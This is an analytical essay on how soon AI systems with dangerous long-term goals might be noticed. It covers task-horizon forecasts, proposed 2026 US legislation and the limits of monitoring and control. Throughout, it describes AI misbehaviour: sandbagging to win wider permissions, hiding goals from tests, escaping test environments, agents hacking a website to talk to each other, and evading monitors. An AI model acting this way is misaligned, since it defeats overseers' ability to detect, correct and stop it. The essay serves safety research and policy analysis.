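Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *The Problem* that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. They think people can still avert a catastrophe, but only with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

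If transformative AI must have long-term goals, and such goals usually lead to power-seeking, then the AI that companies want most is also the most dangerous, and no safer design can do the same work. Any method that reliably removed the goals would also remove the ability. If a company announced an AI that could design rockets but had no long-term goals, either the AI couldn't design them or the company had failed to find its goals. Good behaviour by weaker models would also be much less reassuring, because models would behave well until they became able to do the work.

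People could still use systems below that point, so it matters how much those systems can do. Soares thought one of the main disagreements between Ngo and Yudkowsky was whether "non-scary cognition" could be enough to end the period in which AI might destroy the world. Yudkowsky thought the scary kind would be needed, for example, to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. More generally, he put the threshold at inventing a whole engineering discipline for something that takes too much computation to simulate in full detail. Ngo found this threshold reasonable.

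The first fusion rocket may well be above it, since detailed plasma simulations take a lot of computation and still leave things out. The fiftieth is probably below it, as is most software, most routine engineering and a great deal of medicine. So even if Yudkowsky is right, people could refuse to build the dangerous systems and still get many of the benefits of AI. They would have to give up, or wait much longer for, anything that needs a new kind of engineering.

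### Early and late

Whether people refuse in time depends on what they see beforehand. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but disagreed about the lead-up to highly consequentialist AI, particularly how much other factors would shape the world during that time.

Soares suggested that much of Ngo's hope lay in a "half-capable" window, between systems that mostly repeat shallow patterns and systems that single-mindedly pursue outcomes. In that window, people could learn how to align AI in practice, and might even use the half-capable systems to make the world safe. By Soares's account, Ngo expected a century of progress in ten years and a couple of warning incidents before the crucial decisions, while Yudkowsky expected the crisis to come much sooner and with less warning. Yudkowsky didn't rule the window out, but he said he would be very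 pleasantly surprised by five years of AI that could greatly increase the world's output and was doing so.

The two of them were arguing about whether there would be a window, and they didn't distinguish futures in which people notice what is happening from futures in which they don't. The distinction matters because a window is of little use to people who don't know they are in it. Let X be the level of ability at which systems start to have dangerous long-term goals, and Y the level at which such systems could defeat attempts to stop them. People notice early if they recognise the goals before AI reaches Y, and late if they recognise them afterwards.

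Y has to mean the point when people lose the ability to reduce the risk much, and it is easy to set it too high. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the point to worry about, and that it could come years before anything dramatic happens. For example, if a system had secretly copied itself onto thousands of computers, switching off the original might achieve nothing, even though the system had not yet harmed anyone.

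People could notice late because X and Y happen with no time between them, because the systems hide their goals, or because the few who know can't show anyone else the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent case of secret evidence, though it concerned the speed of research and not goals. METR's staff saw confidential material from the company, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the public version, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. If the first good evidence of long-term goals were kept secret for similar reasons, every government might notice late even though a few dozen people had noticed early.

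Irving (2026) warns in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that people will learn what they most need to know only when it is too late, and gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

The choices then form a short decision tree:

1. Can AI without long-term goals do the most valuable work at a price companies will pay?
   - If it can, people should use it, and prepare for misuse, accidents and careless developers.
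   - If it can't, and AI with such goals would usually seek power, the second question matters.
2. Do people recognise the goals before the systems could defeat attempts to stop them?
   - If they do, they can still decide not to build stronger systems.
   - If they don't, they have to contain systems that may already be working against them.

### How long the early period could last

If task horizon could stand in for ability here, anyone could estimate the time between X and Y. With D as the doubling time, it would be

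D × log₂(Y / X)

where the logarithm counts how many doublings it takes to get from X to Y. Suppose long-term goals first show in systems with a task horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and danger begins at 2,000 hours, a working year. The second figure is 50 times the first. Five doublings multiply a number by 32 and six by 64, so a fiftyfold increase takes about 5.6 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, that is about 20 months. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its measure, gave a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and at seven months the same increase takes more than three years.

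| Goals show at (X) | Danger begins at (Y) | Doublings | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| 500 hours | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2.0 | 7 | 14 |
| 40 hours | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 39.5 |
| 40 hours | 1 million hours (100 engineers for five years) | 14.6 | 53 | 102 |

A mistake about the doubling time matters more than a mistake about Y, because it lengthens or shortens the whole period. If danger begins at 4,000 hours rather than 2,000, people get only one more doubling, or 3.6 months.

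These figures also assume that people notice the goals as soon as they appear. If it took them six months to notice, they would have 14 months left instead of 20. If X is 40 hours, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach it in about two months.

### Why the estimate could be badly wrong

The weakest part of the calculation is X, because METR's chart does not show the point where goals appear. If Christiano is right that reward in many different situations produces lasting goals, a model might acquire one while its task horizon was still short. A model that always did what its overseer would approve of might reach a horizon of a year without acquiring a lasting goal.

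It isn't even clear what a very long horizon would mean. METR explains in its note that a task horizon is not how long a system can work alone. It adds that all the tasks in its main test set are self-contained, while most human projects that take months involve other people. So METR can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project independently or would need the usual guidance from a manager. The difference matters because an AI that needed the guidance could, like Greenblatt's employee, leave the long-term goal to its manager.

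Y is uncertain too, partly because a system's abilities are so uneven. According to the same note, task horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A system with a one-year horizon in programming might therefore be hopeless at other things it would need to resist people. On the other hand, a 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs, such as launching rockets, but a system with a 50% chance of escaping is already dangerous.

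AI may also be much less capable at ordinary work than on the tests. Naam found that OpenAI's horizons on ordinary work were 33 times shorter than METR's scale suggests. If that gap applies generally, and danger begins when a system can do a year of ordinary work, AI would need about five more doublings, which adds 18 months at 3.6 months each. The delay could be longer, since Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

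The doubling time could be biased. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Fithian found that some tenfold increases are much harder than others, which is another reason to doubt that every doubling from a week to a year would take equally long.

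AI may already be shortening the doublings by speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that abilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought automation by AI was probably the main reason the pace had stayed high. Cotra argues that the researchers' work must have sped up much more than twofold, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. A rough model suggests that their work had to go four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress at first, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about twelve times.

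If better AI keeps making research faster, each doubling will take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from a week to a year then takes about 16 months instead of 20. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the same increase takes seven months, and people would have at most 7.2 months, however high Y is. By Cotra's simple extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year.

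There is also evidence that open-ended work is improving more slowly. When Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Forecasts that allow doubling times to change are also very sensitive to the rate of that change. In one well-known model, according to METR's note, changing a single number for this rate can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate programming from 2028 to 2050.

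All these corrections still assume that ability grows fairly smoothly. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said it was entirely reasonable to suspect that AI would go through another surprising revolution before it matched people in general. Suppose a new training method makes task horizons 16 times as long in one step. That uses up four of the 5.6 doublings and shortens the 20 months to six. The new method might also create the goals, as Byrnes would expect if it relied on searching for outcomes instead of imitating people. The first system with dangerous long-term goals could then also be the first one able to defend them. Y/X would then be 1 and its logarithm zero, so there would be no early period.

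## If long-term goals are noticed early

If there is an early period, it might begin when a company finds that a small version of its rocket designer keeps doing slightly worse on one job to get wider permissions for the next. The model couldn't yet design a rocket or get past the company's security staff. Other laboratories would see the same behavior in their own models. People would then have a system with the dangerous kind of goal that they could still switch off.

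### Studying the goal while the system is weak

The company can look for the cause. If it suspects four features of its training (very long projects, chances to gain resources, penalties for problems that people discover weeks later, and rewards on many kinds of job), it has to train 16 models to test every combination. This would cost $32 million with small models at $2 million each. With models that cost $1 billion each, it would cost $16 billion, and some of the models might be able to resist the people studying them.

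The result determines what people have to limit. If only the models that had chances to gain resources acquired the goal, developers can remove those chances from training and lose little. If every model trained on very long projects acquired it, developers have to limit training on long projects, which is the training an engineering company most wants to do. Even then, banning one training method sacrifices less than banning capable AI, so governments are more likely to agree to it.

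A change that removes the behaviour from a small model might only teach a more capable one to hide it. But researchers would at least know what to look for, and other laboratories could check whether the fix worked on their models. The company would have to share its findings first, and it may not want to if competitors could also use them to train better agents.

### Whether warnings lead to action

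Nobody has made a discovery like this, but events in 2026 give a rough idea of how people respond to warnings. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Within days, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Six members introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the same week. One of them, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as an example of what shouldn't be kept secret.

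Most of the ideas were older than the incident that seemed to prompt them. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the FRONTIER Act to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. The two had already proposed compulsory government testing in 2025, in a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration changed its tone after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. The incidents seem mainly to have created urgency about laws that people had already thought of, which is a good reason to draft limits on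 long-term agents before anyone has found one.

The urgency has not yet led to a law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. President Trump still opposed regulation at the time, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

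Once the White House acted, it moved faster than Congress, but an administration can drop measures as quickly as it adopts them. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the Force ordered a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and put an official in charge of setting up incident reporting. By early December it had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

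Companies' reactions were mixed. Anthropic published long investigations of its own incidents. OpenAI's leaders learned that its agents had hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other, but kept this quiet for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited by Irwin (2026) in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

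Optimists can point out that politicians went from vague concern to detailed bills in a few months, even though nobody had died. The forecaster Nate Silver guessed in November, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to a sector such as banking or aviation would shift opinion very quickly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people in the AI industry underestimate how fast Congress can act.

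The pessimistic view is that people get used to incidents, or fix only what the latest one exposed. If each incident has a 20% chance of leading to effective limits, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. If the first has a 20% chance and each later one has half the chance of the one before, because incidents are no longer news, the total is only 34%. The 2026 incidents also involved models breaking into computers, so lawmakers asked for better containment, which is useful but doesn't change the models' goals. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, for example, wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

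The evidence so far favors the pessimists on laws but the optimists on attention. A model that gives up a few points on a test to get wider permissions would also be much less newsworthy than one that hacks a company, though it might be the more important warning.

### Three American bills

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That last point is a change, since a Senate draft in September would have overridden them, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

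| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast abilities grow |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Party support | Democratic, though a Republican co-led the first version | Democratic | Both parties, with one Republican |
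| Stage in early December | First version sent to committee in July, revised version released in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act would come close, in one respect, to restricting an agent with long-term goals in time. Its July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the Secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The small rocket designer can't cause harm on that scale, so the Secretary could use the power only once the system was dangerous. A final order would also expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

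The July version has another gap. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to look for it. A company that found a long-term goal through careful testing might therefore have less to report than one that discovered it by accident. Developers above a certain size would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, but a weak model may not pose one yet. The November revision added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk, which might mean some systems have to be reported earlier.

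The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, who cited researchers' loss of control over rogue agents as a reason to legislate (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Requiring approval before release would keep a dangerous agent away from customers. It would do less about an agent a company uses only in its own research, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

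The SAFE AI Act fits the early case best. The regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and could require a set level of human oversight. For instance, it could limit how much computing power companies use to train models on very long projects, or how many hours an agent works before a person reviews it. Government staff would also test models before companies used them internally, so the staff might find a long-term goal themselves. The sponsors call the draft a floor that states can build on, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

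The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If task horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued as it was going in November. Passing the bill will also take time. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

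A law also needs people to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, which would let companies release models only after an assessment. A regulator can enforce such a rule only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The plan relied on private assessors, an industry that someone would have to build from nothing. With only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two.

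California could act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for giving the state power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on this with the legislature in January.

Outside the United States, the nearest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act. It lets the European Commission tell a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable these powers began in August 2026, but the Act exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to block them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials suspend services, but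 cover only those offered to the public. All of these are better suited to taking a product off sale than to stopping an experiment inside a laboratory, where people would probably first notice a long-term goal.

### Why developers might carry on anyway

A developer may agree that long-term goals are dangerous and still decline to stop by itself. Take two developers, A and B, in a world where only systems with long-term goals can do the most valuable work. If both stop building them, each earns $4 billion from safer products. If one continues alone, it earns 10 and leaves 1 for the other. If both continue, they earn 5 each. But every developer that continues adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 30, so it takes an expected 3 from both. In billions of dollars, the results are:

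| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 4, B 4 | A −2, B 7 |
| A continues | A 7, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B stops, A makes 7 billion by continuing and 4 billion by stopping. If B continues, A loses 1 billion by continuing and 2 billion by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing either way, and the same is true for B. So both continue and each loses 1 billion, although each would have made 4 billion if both had stopped. The table doesn't include everyone else's losses from a disaster.

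Good evidence can change this. Suppose research on weak systems convinces both developers that each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster rather than 10. Continuing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 4 from stopping together, and continuing alongside a rival is worse still. Both would stop without anyone forcing them. But a developer who still thinks the figure is 10 will carry on, so early research has to persuade even the most optimistic developer.

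If it doesn't, developers need a limit that inspectors can check. At ten points, a developer gains $3 billion by continuing while the other stops, so the expected penalty must be larger than $3 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $6 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, or up to $3.65 billion for a single violation that lasted a year. For comparison, Anthropic's stock market launch in November valued it at $1.3 trillion. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which might worry executives more than the fine.

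Inspectors can't yet measure a model's goals, so the easiest limits to verify are probably those on things they can count, such as chips and the computing power used in training.

Anthropic's staff have had a version of this argument. According to the journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, some employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if it couldn't guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea, saying the company could pace its work without hurting itself. On the numbers in the table, a company that stops alone does hurt itself. That is a reason for verifiable limits that bind both companies, and a company that sincerely objects to stopping alone on these grounds would support strong limits.

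The same table could describe two countries, but inspectors are harder to arrange between countries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, but notes that international meetings on AI have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A rival can read a company's promises in a published framework, but it also has to know whether the company is keeping them.

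### What the extra time could buy

People could use the extra time to learn how to build capable systems without the dangerous goals. Ngo hoped that AI could do much of this work. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, he argued that people are more agentic than AI needs to be, because they evolved by acting to survive and each person has to learn about the world from scratch. An AI trained mainly to understand things might surpass human researchers and still be much less inclined to act. It could then help solve alignment before anyone built a system that would decide to take over.

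Yudkowsky thought this had the order backwards. An AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing tiny machines. If you could trust an AI that far, he said, it would make more sense to use it first for some other task that protected the world and needed less trust. He also thought the period when only a few groups had AI of roughly human generality or better would last only three months to two years, even in the best case.

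In a later discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky complained that "AI helping with alignment" could mean three things. The first was a brilliant system that hands over a complete solution, which he thought would be powerful and deadly. The second was help with reading the literature, which he thought would be safe but far too weak. If that were enough to save the world, he said, people should already be spending $50 million on it. The third was clever training methods for translating a network's internal activity into language people can read. Shah meant the third, and thought a system could become very good at such translation without being very general or consequentialist.

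Yudkowsky expected such translations to leave people with stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, and no way to change the systems. Shah replied that people could use adversarial training, which searches for situations where a model behaves badly and trains it on them. People could also respond politically. If the evidence arrives early and others can check it, they can use it to stop the next system from being built, even if nobody knows how to repair the present one. The developers in the table would have stopped if both had believed a higher figure, and readable evidence of a bad goal might persuade them.

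Results from 2026 give Ngo's hope some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is much more than help with reading, and the agents did it without being superintelligent. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he meant work that makes a decisive difference, and that reducing ten known failures in small models falls well short of that.

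The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because it means somebody had already worked out what each failure was and how to measure it, so the agents could try a method and see whether the number went down. There is no agreed measure for a standing goal. Until there is one, agents would have to rely more on judging which ideas are promising. Baig and colleagues found in *TASTE* that agents are bad at this. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

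Suppose eight research proposals compete in a knockout contest. If the judge picks the better proposal in each pair 60% of the time, like the best model in *TASTE*, the best of the eight wins about 22% of the time. It wins 46% of the time if the judge is right 77% of the time, like a human researcher, and 12.5% of the time if coin tosses decide. Poor judgement matters a great deal when testing a proposal takes a year or nobody knows what to measure, but it hardly matters when a quick experiment can score each proposal, because agents can try all eight.

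So the two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that people would find the failure and invent the test, while AI would look for a fix. If finding and judging stay at human speed and take a fifth of researchers' time, one year gained would allow at most five years' worth of alignment research at the human pace. That is a lot, but it may not be enough if researchers spend the first year arguing about what counts as a long-term goal.

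The limits that gain time for safety research could also hinder that research. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Agents that work on making models safer write AI code and run training experiments, just like agents that work on making models more capable. A strict ban would stop both, while an exemption for safety research would give every developer a reason to call its work safety research.

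## If long-term goals are noticed late

The small version of the rocket designer might instead show nothing unusual. It never accepts a worse result in exchange for wider permissions, and it passes every test. The company builds larger versions, gives them more of the work, and discovers that they have goals of their own only when it tries to correct one and can't.

### Three ways to miss the goals

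The goals might appear only in very capable systems. Researchers who study weaker ones would then find nothing because there is nothing to find.

Barnett and Gillen describe how this could happen to an AI that runs a factory. Influence over the staff helps it do the job, so training may leave it valuing influence slightly for its own sake. Suppose it values a good year's production at 100 points and each unit of influence at 0.01 points. If it can gain at most 50 units of influence, they are worth half a point, and production will nearly always come first. If a more capable version with the same goal can gain 100,000 units, they are worth 1,000 points, ten times as much as a good year's production. The dangerous part of the goal therefore has little effect until the AI is capable enough to pursue it.

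Greater knowledge could have a similar effect. Barnett and Gillen imagine a puzzle-solving AI that could cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answers. If its developers penalise it for cheating, it might stop wanting to cheat, or it might wrongly come to believe that cheating doesn't work. Nobody could tell which had happened until the AI learned enough to correct its mistake.

If goals can appear this late, a clean record is a reason to be more optimistic overall, but not to be less careful about the next step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous goals never appear. If they do appear, they are equally likely to do so at any of the next 15 doublings of the task horizon, roughly the distance from 27 hours to the million-hour rocket project. The chance that they appear at the next doubling is then 3.3%. After ten doublings without any sign of them, the chance that they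 will never appear has risen to 75%, but the chance that they appear at the next doubling has also risen, to 5%, because there are fewer doublings left.

A new kind of AI could also replace one that seemed safe, as Byrnes expects. Even accurate knowledge of the old kind might then be little help in understanding the new one. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary optimist complains that Byrnes has no evidence for his fears, and Byrnes answers that today's language models provide no evidence either way. He points instead to the programs of the 2010s that learned by reinforcement or planned ahead. The people who built those programs, he says, will remember that the programs were ruthless when they worked at all. They were far weaker than a rocket designer, but they may resemble the new kind of AI more closely than language models do.

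The replacement could be gradual. If each new model depends slightly more on reinforcement learning and slightly less on imitation, there may be no obvious moment when the old evidence stops applying.

A system could also have long-term goals early and hide them. Passing a test is then evidence against hidden goals only if a system with them would be more likely to fail than one without them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and each test catches 20% of such models. Passing one test lowers the chance to 8.2%, and passing ten independent tests lowers it to 1.2%. But if half of the models with hidden goals can get past every test of this kind, the chance stays above 5% however many tests the model passes.

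The research a company should do depends on why long-term goals might be noticed late. If systems are hiding their goals, the company should study its weaker models closely, since they are probably the worst at hiding. If the goals appear only at high ability, studying weaker models would waste time, and the company should examine each new model before giving it more freedom. If the company is changing its training method, it should build and test small versions of the new design.

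Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment count strange behaviour by AI as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count the absence of such behaviour as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote in late 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal. His complaint is fair, but good behaviour is strongest as evidence when the next system resembles the last one and has no reason to hide anything.

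### How good detection is

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic tries to show in detail that its models don't have dangerous hidden goals. It considers it very unlikely that they have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, which would be little help if such goals appear only at high ability. Anthropic acknowledges that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have an undetected general misalignment.

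Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

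Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The conclusion is still worrying, because the models' abilities are changing faster than anything else in the situation. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, and Anthropic may not be able to tell.

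Developers can miss a model's break-in to outside systems even when there is a written record of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A goal that a model hasn't yet acted on would leave much less evidence.

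Monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this reasoning is becoming less dependable because models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

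Researchers therefore want to look inside the models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed for a complete account of how a neural network works, but this proved difficult. It now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are among the more promising results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The first takes a list of numbers representing the activity at one point in the network and describes that activity in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate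 reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about what the network was doing.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. People would need to know this kind of thing about a system that behaves well only when watched. AI agents were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the tool.

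However, the training rewards accurate numbers rather than true descriptions, so a description could be partly wrong and still help the second model enough to earn a reward. The experiment with the misaligned model was also easier to score than a real investigation, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the model. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this general kind in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

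Detectors for narrower problems are easier to check. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks and describes probes that detect it. Researchers can often confirm that a model cheated by looking at what it did, but to confirm a hidden long-term goal, they might have to wait until the model acted on it.

The monitors may also be untrustworthy. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main way companies oversee the agents they use internally. If training gave the rocket designer a hidden goal, it may have given the same goal to a monitor trained in a similar way. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside each company and check whether the monitors cover every internal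 use, would detect a rogue agent and can be trusted.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most companies' claims are still too vague to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence.

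### What control would have to achieve

A company that can't rule out bad goals in an AI needs control, meaning measures that keep the AI from doing serious harm whatever its goals are. By Barnett and Gillen's definition, people control a misaligned AI only if it can't cause bad outcomes and they can still get it to complete hard tasks. Locking the rocket designer in a vault meets the first condition but not the second, because the company can't get a rocket from it.

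Control also has to be in place before anyone knows it is necessary, because if people notice an AI's long-term goals late, they won't have time to set up safeguards.

Barnett and Gillen are pessimistic partly because a large research project gives an AI years' worth of human labour to do, and with it many opportunities to cause irreversible harm. Suppose the million-hour rocket project includes one such opportunity for every 40 hours of work, or 25,000 in total. If oversight fails at one in 100,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one failure is 22%. If it fails at one in 10,000, the chance is 92%. These figures may be too low, because they treat failures as random, and a system with a bad goal could behave perfectly until it found a weak point.

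The AI could also do poor work on purpose without trying to escape. Honest research often reaches dead ends too, so a wasted year wouldn't prove that anything was wrong.

Careful oversight is also slow. Barnett and Gillen imagine an assistant that does four hours of human research almost instantly and then reports to a person, who gives it the next task. To do 30 times as much as the person could alone in a 12-hour day, it has to produce 360 hours of work. That is 90 tasks, so the person has eight minutes to understand four hours of new science and decide what to do next. Taking longer quickly removes the advantage:

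| Time the person spends on each task | Tasks in a 12-hour day | Output compared with the person working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 90 | 30 times |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 8 times |
| 1 hour | 12 | 4 times |
| 4 hours | 3 | The same |

The company could try to make the assistant safer by erasing its memory after each task, but Barnett and Gillen think the assistant would then spend all its time catching up. If it keeps its memory, it can carry plans from one task to the next, so its plans are no longer limited to four hours.

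The table is too pessimistic about work that is easy to check. A computer can verify a long mathematical proof in much less time than it took to write, and engineers can test an engine and reject a bad one without following all the reasoning behind its design. More reviewers would also help if the work is easy to divide. The argument is most convincing for choosing research directions, because people may not know for years whether a choice was good.

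Barnett and Gillen also accept that close monitoring can make escape much harder without making useful work much harder. They want as many layers of security as possible if people do build misaligned powerful systems, but they don't expect those layers to be enough.

### Control at intermediate levels of ability

Carlsmith would use systems of intermediate ability to help make the next generation safe, so people wouldn't have to control every future system themselves. If these systems follow instructions about as reliably as the models of late 2025, he thinks people could plausibly get a lot of useful work from them, including alignment research.

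A smaller project also gives oversight fewer chances to fail. If the useful alignment research takes 50,000 hours instead of a million, the same assumptions give 1,250 dangerous opportunities. If oversight fails once in every 100,000 of these, the chance of at least one failure falls from 22% to about 1.2%. A less capable system would probably also be worse at recognising a failure and exploiting it.

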